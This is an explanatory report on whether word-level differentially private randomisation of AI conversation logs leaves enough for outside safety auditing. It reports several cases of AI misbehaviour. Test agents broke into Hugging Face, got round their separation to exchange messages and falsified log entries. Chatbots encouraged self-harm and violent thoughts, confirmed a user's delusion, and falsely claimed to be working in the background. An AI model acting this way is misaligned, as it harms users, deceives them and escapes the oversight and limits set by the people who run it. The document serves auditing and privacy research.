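# Releasing AI Conversation Logs to Outside Auditors under Differential Privacy: Does Word-Level Randomisation Leave Enough for Safety Analysis?

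## Conversation logs, their auditors and the idea of differential privacy

A conversation log is the stored text of an exchange between a user and an AI system. For a chatbot, it contains the user's messages and the model's replies, usually with times and an account identifier. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, the log records what the agent read, which commands it ran and what results it got back. Companies that operate these systems keep very large numbers of logs, which include what people type about their illnesses, debts, marriages and employers.

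The same logs are the most direct record of what the systems do wrong, so people outside the company have reasons to want them. Evaluators may want to check whether a company's stated safeguards work in real use. Regulators look into complaints, courts need evidence when a lawsuit depends on what a chatbot told somebody, and researchers study how people and AI systems interact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, lists system logs (a category wider than conversation text) and user complaints among the things auditors may need, alongside model weights and staff emails. Few outsiders have this kind of access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often work with "black-box" access, meaning they send inputs to a deployed system and look at its outputs. They therefore don't see other users'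 conversations, which the company holds.

Deleting names before releasing the logs is not thought to be enough, because a job, a town, a diagnosis or a habit of phrasing can still identify someone. One proposal is to also replace words at random, with the amount of randomness calculated so that the logs meet a mathematical standard called differential privacy.

Facebook has already released sensitive data to outsiders under differential privacy. In April 2018 it agreed with a group of academic and funding organisations to give researchers data on social media and elections. Kifer, Messing and colleagues, who advised Facebook on privacy or worked there, recount in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) that the partners first planned to rely on k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its identifying attributes with several others. They dropped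 this plan after privacy researchers objected. Facebook instead released a table of web addresses with counts of how users had acted on each one, and added random noise to every count. It did not add noise to the addresses, because users had already shared them publicly, and only removed details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Conversation logs can't be released this way because the text is the sensitive part.

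### What the guarantee is

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives an example of how exact answers can leak private information. A company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000, though neither announcement mentioned him. If the company had added enough random noise to both averages, nobody could tell how much of the change came from Rick's salary and how much from the noise.

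The definition that makes this precise dates from 2006, and its journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Call any randomised procedure that turns private data into a released output a mechanism, M. Call two inputs x and x′ neighbours if they differ only by the thing one wants to hide, for instance the data of one person. Then M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

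Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

In words, any output would have been nearly as likely if that one person's data had been different or absent. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless. The probabilities may differ by up to about 11% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is a very weak guarantee. Since x and x′ can swap places, the bound holds in both directions. A common relaxation adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side as a margin for failure.

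This worst-case guarantee holds even for the most revealing pair of neighbours and the most revealing output, regardless of what the snooper already knows or how much computing power he has. It also limits how well he can guess the input. Suppose he uses only the output to test whether the input was x or x′, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, which means concluding x′ when the input was x. At ε = 1, when the input is x′, the test can detect it at most e × 5%, or 13.6%, of the time.

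Differential privacy still allows people to learn about the world. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes learns something about her health. Dwork and colleagues do not count that as a breach, because the study would have found the same without her. This suits an audit, which can report that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice without exposing any particular teenager's conversation.

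Still, the label "differentially private" deserves some suspicion. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, proved that ADePT, a published method for rewriting text, did not meet the definition of differential privacy its designers claimed it met. For typical model sizes, they had underestimated the noise required by a factor of roughly 6 to 32. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now has an official guide to judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). When NIST announced the guide, it described the technology as relatively mature but lacking standards, and gave the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible.

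### One yes/no question at ε = 1

The simplest mechanism for differential privacy, randomised response, is older than the definition. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys that ask embarrassing questions. In the usual version, the respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Any yes may have come from the coin, so she can always deny that it was her real answer.

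Dwork and colleagues restate this with a coin whose bias depends on ε. The respondent reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, the probability of a true report is e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and the probability of a false one is about 27%. The ratio between the two is e, the largest the definition allows for this ε.

Now take 10,000 users and ask, of each one, whether he or she has told the chatbot about plans for self-harm. Suppose that 1,000 have. Of these, about 731 come out as a yes. Of the other 9,000, about 2,421 also come out as a yes, falsely. The auditor receives about 3,152 yeses, or 31.5%, three times the true rate. But she knows the odds of the coin, and can undo its effect on average:

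true rate ≈ (observed rate − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = (0.315 − 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 10%.

The estimate has a standard deviation of about 96 users, so the auditor can say that the true number is probably between 800 and 1,200. She cannot tell which users they are, because more than three quarters of those marked yes are false alarms. If the true number had been 10 instead of 1,000, she could not have distinguished it from zero with an error that large.

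### Who adds the noise

Randomised response belongs to the local model of differential privacy. Each record is randomised separately, typically before it leaves the person's device, and whoever collects the answers never sees the originals. In the central model, a trusted holder computes on all the true records and randomises only the result.

The central model is much more accurate. For the self-harm question, a trusted holder could count the true yeses and add a single random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. At ε = 1 the standard deviation of that noise is about 1.4 users, whether there are ten thousand users or ten million. The central model therefore gives 1,000 give or take 1.4, while the local model at the same ε gives 1,000 give or take 96. The gap widens with the square root of the number of users. The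 central model's weakness is its trusted holder, which Fioretto and colleagues call a single point of failure because a breach or misuse there exposes everyone at once.

Conversation logs fall awkwardly between the central and local models. As in the central model, the AI company already holds the original texts, and the aim is to protect them from whoever receives the release. But a procedure that randomises each text separately and passes it on is in effect local, as Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) point out in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, and it needs the local model's heavy noise. The advantage is that the auditor gets texts to read, whereas the central model would usually give her a number.

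### What follows from the definition

Differential privacy has a post-processing property, which means that nothing done to an output afterwards can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. An auditor may run a language model over a randomised log to guess the missing words, or compare the log with a leaked customer database, without changing ε. The property also limits what auditors can learn, because no software can recover a distinction that the noise has removed.

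The ε values of separate releases add up, which is called composition and is why people in the field speak of a privacy budget. If a company gives a regulator one randomised version of its logs at ε = 1, and later gives a university a freshly randomised version at ε = 2, anyone who obtains both has, in effect, a release at ε = 3, and the permitted ratio of probabilities rises to about 20. If the company had instead given the university a copy of the regulator's version, the total would have stayed at ε = 1.

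Protection also weakens in proportion to the number of differences a mechanism has to hide. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private for inputs that differ in one place, it is kε-differentially private for inputs that differ in k places, because the first input can be changed into the second in k steps, and each step multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. This property is called group privacy. If ε is 0.1 for one difference, it is 1 for ten differences and 10 for a hundred, which again allows a factor of 22,000. To cover k differences at a total of ε, the mechanism has to run at ε/k. This matters for text because even one text can contain many words. Mattern and colleagues show that a mechanism that uses ε for each word may use as much as nε for a text of n words.

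### Choosing at random, with a preference

Adding noise works for counts. It makes no sense for a word, or for any other output that a company has to pick from a list. For such cases there is the exponential mechanism, from McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). It needs a set of possible outputs y and a score q(y; x), which measures how good the output y would be if the data are x. It also needs the score's sensitivity Δ, the most that any option's score can change between neighbouring inputs. The mechanism then picks y with probability

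Pr[y] = exp(ε q(y; x) / 2Δ) / Σ exp(ε q(y′; x) / 2Δ),

where the sum runs over all the possible outputs y′. Better options are exponentially more likely, but every option has some chance. Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, gives the short proof that this is private. Moving to a neighbouring input changes the top of the fraction by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the bottom by at most the same again, which makes e^ε together.

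Suppose a company wants to name the most common kind of harm in a batch of user reports, of which 50 concern fraud, 49 self-harm and 47 harassment. Each harm's score is its number of reports. Adding or removing one report changes any score by at most 1, so Δ = 1. At ε = 1 the weights, relative to fraud, are 1, e^(−0.5) = 0.61 and e^(−1.5) = 0.22. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probability of choosing each harm: 55% for fraud, 33% for self-harm and 12% for harassment. Choosing the right answer only 55% of the time is appropriate when three reports separate first from last. With 500, 490 and 470 reports, fraud would be chosen 99.3% of the time.

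Desfontaines explains in *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* that the 2 in the formula can be dropped when an added record can only raise scores, as is the case here. Without the 2, the chances become 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% at the same ε.

A long list of options makes the choice worse, because many poor options with tiny weights can together outweigh the good one. By Smith's bound, the chosen option scores on average at most 2Δ(ln d + 1)/ε below the best one, where d is the number of options. At ε = 1 and Δ = 1, the bound is about 4 for three options and about 24 for 50,000, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model.

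### The question for conversation logs

Smith notes that randomised response is very nearly a case of this mechanism. The possible outputs are all strings of n yes/no answers, and a string's score is the number of places where it agrees with the true string. If words from a vocabulary replace the yes/no answers, the output is a whole conversation, randomised word by word, that a company could give to an auditor.

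Differential privacy may not suit an auditor, because the inequality applies equally to a snooper who wants to know which illness a user has and to an auditor who wants to know whether the chatbot told that user to stop taking her medicine. In the local model, any two texts normally count as neighbours. Habernal gives an example from a set of flight enquiries. After reading a randomised request for a ticket from Tacoma to San Jose on the first of April, one has to allow that the customer really asked about flying from Columbus to Indianapolis on a Monday morning. This protects the customer but makes it very hard to find the one dangerous reply in a pile of logs, and Mattern and colleagues doubt that data randomised under so strong a condition are still useful to an analyst.

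Dwork and colleagues add a more general reason for doubt. They prove that for any one-off private release, some simple statistics cannot be estimated from it unless the number of records grows exponentially with the length of each record. Conversations are very long records. The theorem does not specify which statistics can still be estimated, so a release could still suit some purposes at the expense of others.

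There is some hope, because the snooper and the auditor often want different information. In the self-harm example, the rate could be recovered but the individual answers could not. A company could also count only similar texts as neighbours, so that the noise hides a changed name or diagnosis but leaves larger differences between conversations visible. But a harmful episode can be as small as a diagnosis, sometimes a single phrase in one conversation out of a million. It is therefore unclear whether a randomised text can avoid exposing a person and still help an auditor find harm.

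## What auditors need to find in the logs

Safety analysis covers different tasks, and whether randomised logs are good enough depends on the task. An auditor who wants to know how many users talk to a chatbot about suicide needs only a number, but finding out what the chatbot told one of them requires reading the conversation. Four tasks come up repeatedly in published work on logs: estimating how often a known harm occurs, finding and reading individual episodes, discovering harms that nobody had listed, and reconstructing a sequence of events across many logs. An episode is the stretch of a log in which something harmful happens, anything from one phrase to several conversations.

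Auditors need different information from the logs for different tasks. Estimating a rate requires only a count, but recognising an episode requires at least the gist of a passage, meaning what it is about and roughly what it asserts. Some judgements depend on exact wording, down to a "not" or a file name. Others depend on the order of words in a sentence or messages in a conversation.

### How often a known harm occurs

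AI companies publish some rates themselves. The best known are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that these numbers might change significantly as its methods improved.

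Newer figures, from January 2026, cover Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for whether they could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. Anthropic reports severe forms of these in roughly 1 in 1,300, 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000 conversations, respectively. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

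Most of these numbers measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. They also excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the rates don't cover deliberate misuse.

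The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can't be compared directly, because one company counts users and messages and the other counts conversations. An auditor who receives separate conversations can estimate the base rate, which is the share of conversations that contain an episode, but she can't estimate the share of users affected unless she can tell which conversations belong to the same person. The number of users affected shows the scale of the problem. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people a week.

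For this task, the auditor's final answer requires only counts, but somebody has to produce them from text. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. An auditor who receives only the counts has to trust both models. If she receives randomised text instead, she can run her own classifier, but it will work only if enough of the gist survives.

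Rare harms cause trouble even with perfect text. Suppose there are 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A very good classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones (its recall) and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Then

true flags = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false flags = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are right = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%.

About eleven in twelve flagged conversations are harmless. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in 760 conversations per million. At that rate, the same classifier would produce 684 true flags and again about 1,000 false ones, so about 41% of its flags would be right.

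The auditor can try to correct for the false alarms as she did for randomised response, by subtracting the expected number and rescaling:

true rate ≈ (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001, or 100 in a million.

This works only if she knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. Suppose she believes it is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%. The classifier then flags about 1,190 conversations, and she concludes that 211 were harmful. If the rate is really 0.09%, her estimate is negative. She would have to check about 100,000 harmless conversations by hand to measure the false-alarm rate to within about 10%.

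Reading the 1,090 flagged conversations is far less work, taking about 91 hours at five minutes each. She finds that 90 are real and divides by the classifier's recall of 0.9 to get a total of 100. The recall has to come from a separate test set of known cases, because the ten episodes the classifier missed are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations, and nobody will find them by reading at random. So even producing a single number requires somebody to read text, although that person could work for the company and pass on only the result.

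Sorting conversations by topic would reduce false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for these harms in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development. If all 100 harmful conversations in the example were among 100,000 on personal topics, running the classifier on only those 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, and nearly half of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. Sorting requires only the gist of a conversation, so it may still work after a good deal of randomisation.

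### Finding the episodes and reading them

Checking flags already requires auditors to find individual episodes, and for that they need much more than the topic. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) show how much more in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. They then used a language model to check each message for 28 features, such as a user's romantic interest in the chatbot or a chatbot's claim to be sentient.

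The researchers compared the model's marks with 560 of their own. Agreement was 0.566 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.613 that the researchers reached among themselves. Even in logs from people who had come forward because of harm, they validated only 69 messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot often responded by acknowledging the user's feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases.

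Establishing this requires knowing who wrote each message and what it was replying to, so the model that did the marking also saw the three preceding messages. Exact wording matters too. "You should not stop taking the tablets" is usually sound advice, but it becomes dangerous if a mechanism replaces "not" with "really", even though both versions are about stopping medication. Sharma and colleagues describe severe cases in which Claude answered a user's story of persecution with "CONFIRMED". If a random word replaced that reply, a reader would still see that the user felt persecuted but not that Claude had agreed.

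Judging a reply is hard even when every word is intact. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. They would presumably agree less often if some of the words had been replaced at random.

The deniability that randomised response gives users would also cover the chatbot's replies. An auditor who finds a reply encouraging self-harm can't prove that the chatbot wrote it, and the company can deny it until somebody checks the original. A randomised release could still help auditors decide which originals to check, if detection works well enough.

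### Harms that nobody had listed

A classifier needs a description of what to look for, but some failures are ones nobody expected. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for these. It uses language models to pick out past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and to judge whether the chatbot caused it, then groups the results into themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models, so mood is a useful but far from reliable clue.

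Several of the failures she lists would not be visible in any single message. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and later contradicted itself about its progress. In another, it ended almost every message with the same offer of further help for eight turns in a row, until the user asked it to stop. An analyst would have to see the messages to notice either failure. A third user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous language and received one that deleted entire rows. An analyst could tell that something had gone wrong only from the user's later complaint, and would need the wording of the request to understand why.

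Moore and colleagues also began without a fixed list. Five of them read samples from the logs and three logs in full, and the team drew up 53 candidate features. The team cut these to 28 over three rounds. In each round, people and a model marked the same messages, and the team examined where they disagreed. Much of this work involved using real sentences to decide exactly what a feature meant.

Counts are sometimes enough for the first half of the job. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which ran nine AI models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each. This produced 6,390 agent logs, or transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. Evaluators usually report the share of tasks each model solved. To find out whether those shares were misleading, the institute's staff read a sample of failed attempts,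 then checked the larger collection for what they had noticed.

One model stood out by length alone, because about 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long. Staff read these and found that 95% of the model's messages were versions of one apology and refusal. The model had mostly typed it into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute therefore could not tell from these failures whether the model would have solved the tasks had it tried. Staff then searched for one exact refusal sentence and found it in 30% of this model's transcripts and 10% of another's.

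Replacing words one for one would preserve the unusual lengths but might not preserve the sentence that explained them. For subtler patterns, such as a model that politely gives up halfway through a task, the institute asked a language model whether each message contained a given statement or something equivalent. Because these scans look for meaning rather than exact wording, they should tolerate some word changes. But the institute found them more reliable on single messages than on whole transcripts, and in a short message, changing even a few words could obscure the meaning.

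### Reconstructing events across many logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the logs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

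The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. According to Wijk and colleagues, they planned a single visit at the end of July but returned twice in August, at OpenAI's invitation, because the first data had gaps. No court had ordered the access, and the investigators took no payment. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report, and it limited them to quoting thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redaction removed information important to their conclusions.

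The investigators received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). They also received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of which were fragments of files and about 63,000 of which were individual messages. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

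The three investigators couldn't read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked passages by hand where they could. They say their AI helpers were often unreliable, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Yet they say they could not have done the work in six days without it. Because the text was intact, a person could check an AI helper's account against the record.

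Some of their findings would probably survive a loss of detail, for instance that activity on the message board peaked on July 11. Many others depended on exact strings of characters:

- **Choosing the transcripts.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit it supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for the address of the message board. This larger set held well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity, apart from small gaps within individual transcripts.
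- **Linking messages to agents.** The investigators checked that coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They used the same kind of tracing to work out who had told whom what.
- **Recognising names.** Until their third visit they thought that a word which kept turning up in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. It was an agent's name.
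- **Detecting false records.** At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified as experiments. The cases the investigators found were obvious, because the recorded output did not fit the recorded command.

Word-level randomisation would badly damage all of these. If a mechanism replaces a name independently each time it occurs, the name becomes many different words and no longer connects one log to another. A mismatch between a command and its output would no longer be a warning sign, because random replacements would create mismatches everywhere. The order of actions was already hard to establish from the original logs, which had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times approximately. Compressed files are the most fragile, since a few wrong characters can make one impossible to open.

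The Hugging Face logs recorded agents on test tasks, and the only reason the published report gives for withholding details is intellectual property. Users' conversations raise greater privacy concerns, and they too can form a sequence. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues pasted the same text into several conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality. An analyst can see this only if the conversations are linked and the text still matches. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users across conversations because privacy restrictions limited them to one conversation at a time. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

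### Requirements for a release

Auditors can use these requirements to test a release. The pass marks below are suggestions, and auditors should set their own before they see the release.

| Task | Counts | Gist | Exact wording | Order | A release passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Estimate how often a known harm occurs | Enough for the answer | Needed if the auditor runs her own classifier | Needed by whoever checks the flags | Sometimes | the estimate is within a factor of two of the true rate |
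| (b) Find episodes and read them | Not enough | Needed to find them | Needed to judge them | Needed | auditors find most known episodes and judge them as readers of the originals do |
| (c) Discover unlisted harms | Can show where to look | Needed | Often needed to explain the cause | Needed | auditors identify harms that were not on their list |
| (d) Reconstruct events across logs | Not enough | Needed for motives | Needed for names, commands and links between logs | Needed, across logs as well as within them | auditors get the same actors and sequence as from the originals |

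## Choosing which differences between logs to hide

Suppose two companies each release conversation logs at ε = 1. One limits what a snooper can learn about any single word, and the other limits what a snooper can learn about everything one person ever typed. Both describe their releases truthfully, but the second guarantee is far stronger. ε limits only how much the probabilities of different outputs can change between neighbouring inputs, and the companies have defined "neighbouring" differently. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, warns that guarantees under different definitions are generally not comparable, and adds that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the choice.

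An invented chat shows what each relation covers. A user writes "I have epilepsy and I drive a school bus", and the chatbot answers "It is not safe to drive". The log has 15 tokens if each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count. The snooper wants to learn the diagnosis, and the auditor wants to know whether the advice was safe.

### One changed token

Under the narrowest relation, two logs are neighbours if they differ in only one token. *STAMP* (2026), a method for randomising text before it goes to a remote language model, defines its guarantee this way. For any two tokens in the vocabulary, each possible output must be nearly as likely from one as from the other. The log with "asthma" in place of "epilepsy" is therefore a neighbour of the real one. Even if a snooper already knows the other 14 words, the evidence from the output favours one disease over the other by a factor of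 at most 2.7 at ε = 1.

The weakness is that the other words can reveal the diagnosis even when the mechanism meets its guarantee for the word that names it. A driver with asthma would probably have received a different answer, so a snooper who works out that the chatbot advised against driving will think epilepsy more likely.

Repetition causes a similar problem. Steiner (2023), in *Differentially Private Approximate Pattern Matching*, uses the one-position relation for strings such as a customer's list of purchases. An algorithm that is private under this relation conceals the purchase of a single pregnancy test but may still reveal that the customer buys chocolate every day. Similarly, it would protect a user who mentions epilepsy once but may not protect one who asks about it every evening.

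Even this narrow relation hinders the auditor. "It is quite safe to drive" differs from the real reply in one token, so the log with the safe answer and the log with the dangerous one are neighbours. Steiner points out that no differentially private algorithm can solve exact phrase search, because for any phrase there are two neighbouring strings, only one of which contains it. The guarantee therefore rules out an exact search for "quite safe to drive".

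### Up to k substitutions

A company can widen the relation by raising the protected distance, k. *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems with Application to Markov Chains* (Chen, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) treats two strings of the same length as neighbours if they differ in at most k positions (a Hamming distance of at most k). The paper is about vehicles and robots, and it uses "word" to mean a whole string of symbols, such as a route, so its "word differential privacy" refers to whole strings, not single words. In its example, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid, and each route is a list of nine cells. At k = 3, two routes that differ in two cells are neighbours, but a third route that differs from both in more than three cells is a neighbour of neither.

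At k = 2, the real chat has a neighbour in which the user has asthma and the chatbot answers "It is quite safe to drive". Changing the reply along with the disease makes the alternative more believable and hides the trace that the diagnosis leaves in the reply. The snooper may still learn anything that takes more than two substitutions to change. Replacing "drive a school bus" with "work in an office" takes four, so the guarantee for k = 2 doesn't cover that version of the chat.

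A mechanism that randomises each token separately gives some protection at larger distances too, but, as group privacy implies, it weakens with every extra difference. Mattern and colleagues multiply the ratios of probabilities token by token. The ratio is 1 where two logs have the same token and at most e^ε where they differ. If x and x′ differ in d positions, then for any output z

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(dε) × Pr[M(x′) = z].

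At ε = 1 per token, the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of up to 7.4 between two conversations that differ in two tokens, and by a factor of up to about 3.3 million if they differ in 15. For two 1,000-token conversations that differ at every position, the bound is ε = 1,000, which allows a factor of e^1,000, a number with 435 digits. The guarantee then no longer rules out a snooper reading the conversation, though this doesn't mean that one could. To bring the total back to 1, the company would have to set ε to 0.001 per token, and any replacement would then be almost equally likely whatever the original word was.

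Some newer studies set a total ε for each document and then divide it among the words. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) gives every document the same total and notes that previous work had missed this step. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) does the same for longer pieces of text and compares ways of dividing the total. If a total of 10 is divided equally, each token of a ten-token message gets 1 and each token of a 1,000-token conversation gets 0.01. Long conversations, in which a user's delusions have had time to grow, are therefore scrambled the most.

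### Insertions, deletions and the problem of length

People vary what they write by adding and dropping words, and the Hamming distance is a poor measure of such changes. Suppose the user had begun with "Hello". The edit distance between the original log and the new one is 1, because they differ by one insertion. But the insertion moves every original word along by one place, so "Hello" stands where "I" stood, "I" where "have" stood, and so on. All 15 positions differ, with one word left over, so a Hamming guarantee for k = 2, or even k = 10, does not cover the added greeting.

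Strictly speaking, the Hamming distance isn't defined for texts of different lengths. Mattern and colleagues prove that a mechanism that preserves length gives no guarantee between such texts at any ε. Let Z be the set of all outputs with 15 tokens. The original log always produces an output in Z, so its probability is 1. The log with "Hello" always produces 16 tokens, so its probability is 0. Differential privacy would require

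1 ≤ e^ε × 0,

which is false however large ε is. The failure margin δ could rescue the inequality only if it were 1, and then the guarantee would be empty. Designers of word-level mechanisms get round this by promising protection only among texts of equal length, which leaves the length itself exposed. If a company randomises a conversation message by message, the release shows how long each message was. For a conversation of fifty messages, that list of lengths is probably unique, and anyone who has seen the original or a record of its size could find it again.

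The company could instead pad every log with blanks to a common length and randomise the blanks like any other token. The chats with and without "Hello" differ in 16 positions when padded to 20 tokens. Adding the same word at the end would change only one position, so the strength of the protection would depend on where in the chat the word appears.

Edit distance treats both additions alike. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (Jones, Leahy and Hale, 2018) defined neighbours as strings within k insertions, deletions or substitutions of each other, but it built a mechanism only for substitutions and left insertions and deletions for later work. The three returned to the subject with Bo Chen in 2022 and decided against edit distance.

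Chen and colleagues preferred a neighbour relation that keeps string length fixed, because of how deletions affect routes. If strings of different lengths count as neighbours, a mechanism may release a string shorter than the original. When the string is a car's list of junctions, a deletion loses part of the location history and can leave two consecutive junctions that no road connects.

These reasons are much weaker for chat. The position of a word in a message has no fixed meaning, whereas the fifth entry in a route records where the car was at the fifth step. A sentence that has lost the word "school" usually still makes sense. Even in a route, a substitution can do as much damage as a deletion by putting in a junction on the other side of town, and Chen and colleagues need a separate version of their mechanism to keep the moves feasible. The reasons are stronger for AI agents' logs,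 where one missing command can make the next output impossible to explain. They also apply to a few small words in chat, since deleting "not" from "It is not safe to drive" reverses its meaning. Still, edit distance better describes which conversations resemble each other, and the main reason to use Hamming distance is that it makes the mechanism easier to build.

Under edit distance, the snooper may still learn the approximate length and anything that takes more than k edits to change. The table compares the original chat with four alternatives. Its last column assumes a length-preserving mechanism with ε = 1 per token.

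| Alternative to the original chat | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Total ε between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asthma" for "epilepsy" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, and "quite" for "not" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Hello" added at the start | Undefined (16 after padding) | 1 | No bound (16 after padding) |
| Another 15-token chat with no word in the same place | 15 | Up to 15 | 15 |

### One whole conversation

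A company may also ignore the wording and count two sets of logs as neighbours if they differ in one conversation. This can mean that one set lacks the conversation or that it has a different one in its place. Ponomareva and colleagues consider replacement about twice as strong as removal, since it amounts to one removal and one addition. Replacement fits a release with one randomised text per conversation, because such a release already reveals the number of conversations.

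The epilepsy chat is now a neighbour of a chat about pasta recipes, so at a small ε the snooper can't confidently learn even the topic. Text randomised to that standard is of little use to a reader, as with Habernal's flight enquiries.

The pattern across conversations stays exposed. If the driver discusses epilepsy in 30 chats, each with ε = 1, the total ε is 30.

In *Synopsis*, a system for journalists to track topics in donated WhatsApp messages, Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025) chose to protect individual messages. They argue that hiding differences of only a word or a sentence still reveals a lot about each message. Protecting whole users would require enough noise to hide the few people who send enormous numbers of messages, which would make the results useless, and those people are often the ones journalists want to investigate. They warn against copying the design where the company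 that runs the service is involved, because its incentives are different. That warning applies to an AI company that releases its own logs.

### Everything one user wrote

Under user-level privacy, two sets of logs are neighbours if one contains all of a user's conversations and the other contains none of them. At a small ε, the snooper can't tell with confidence whether the bus driver ever used the chatbot. Kifer and colleagues describe one intermediate unit, month-level privacy, which hides what a user did in any one month but can reveal long-term habits.

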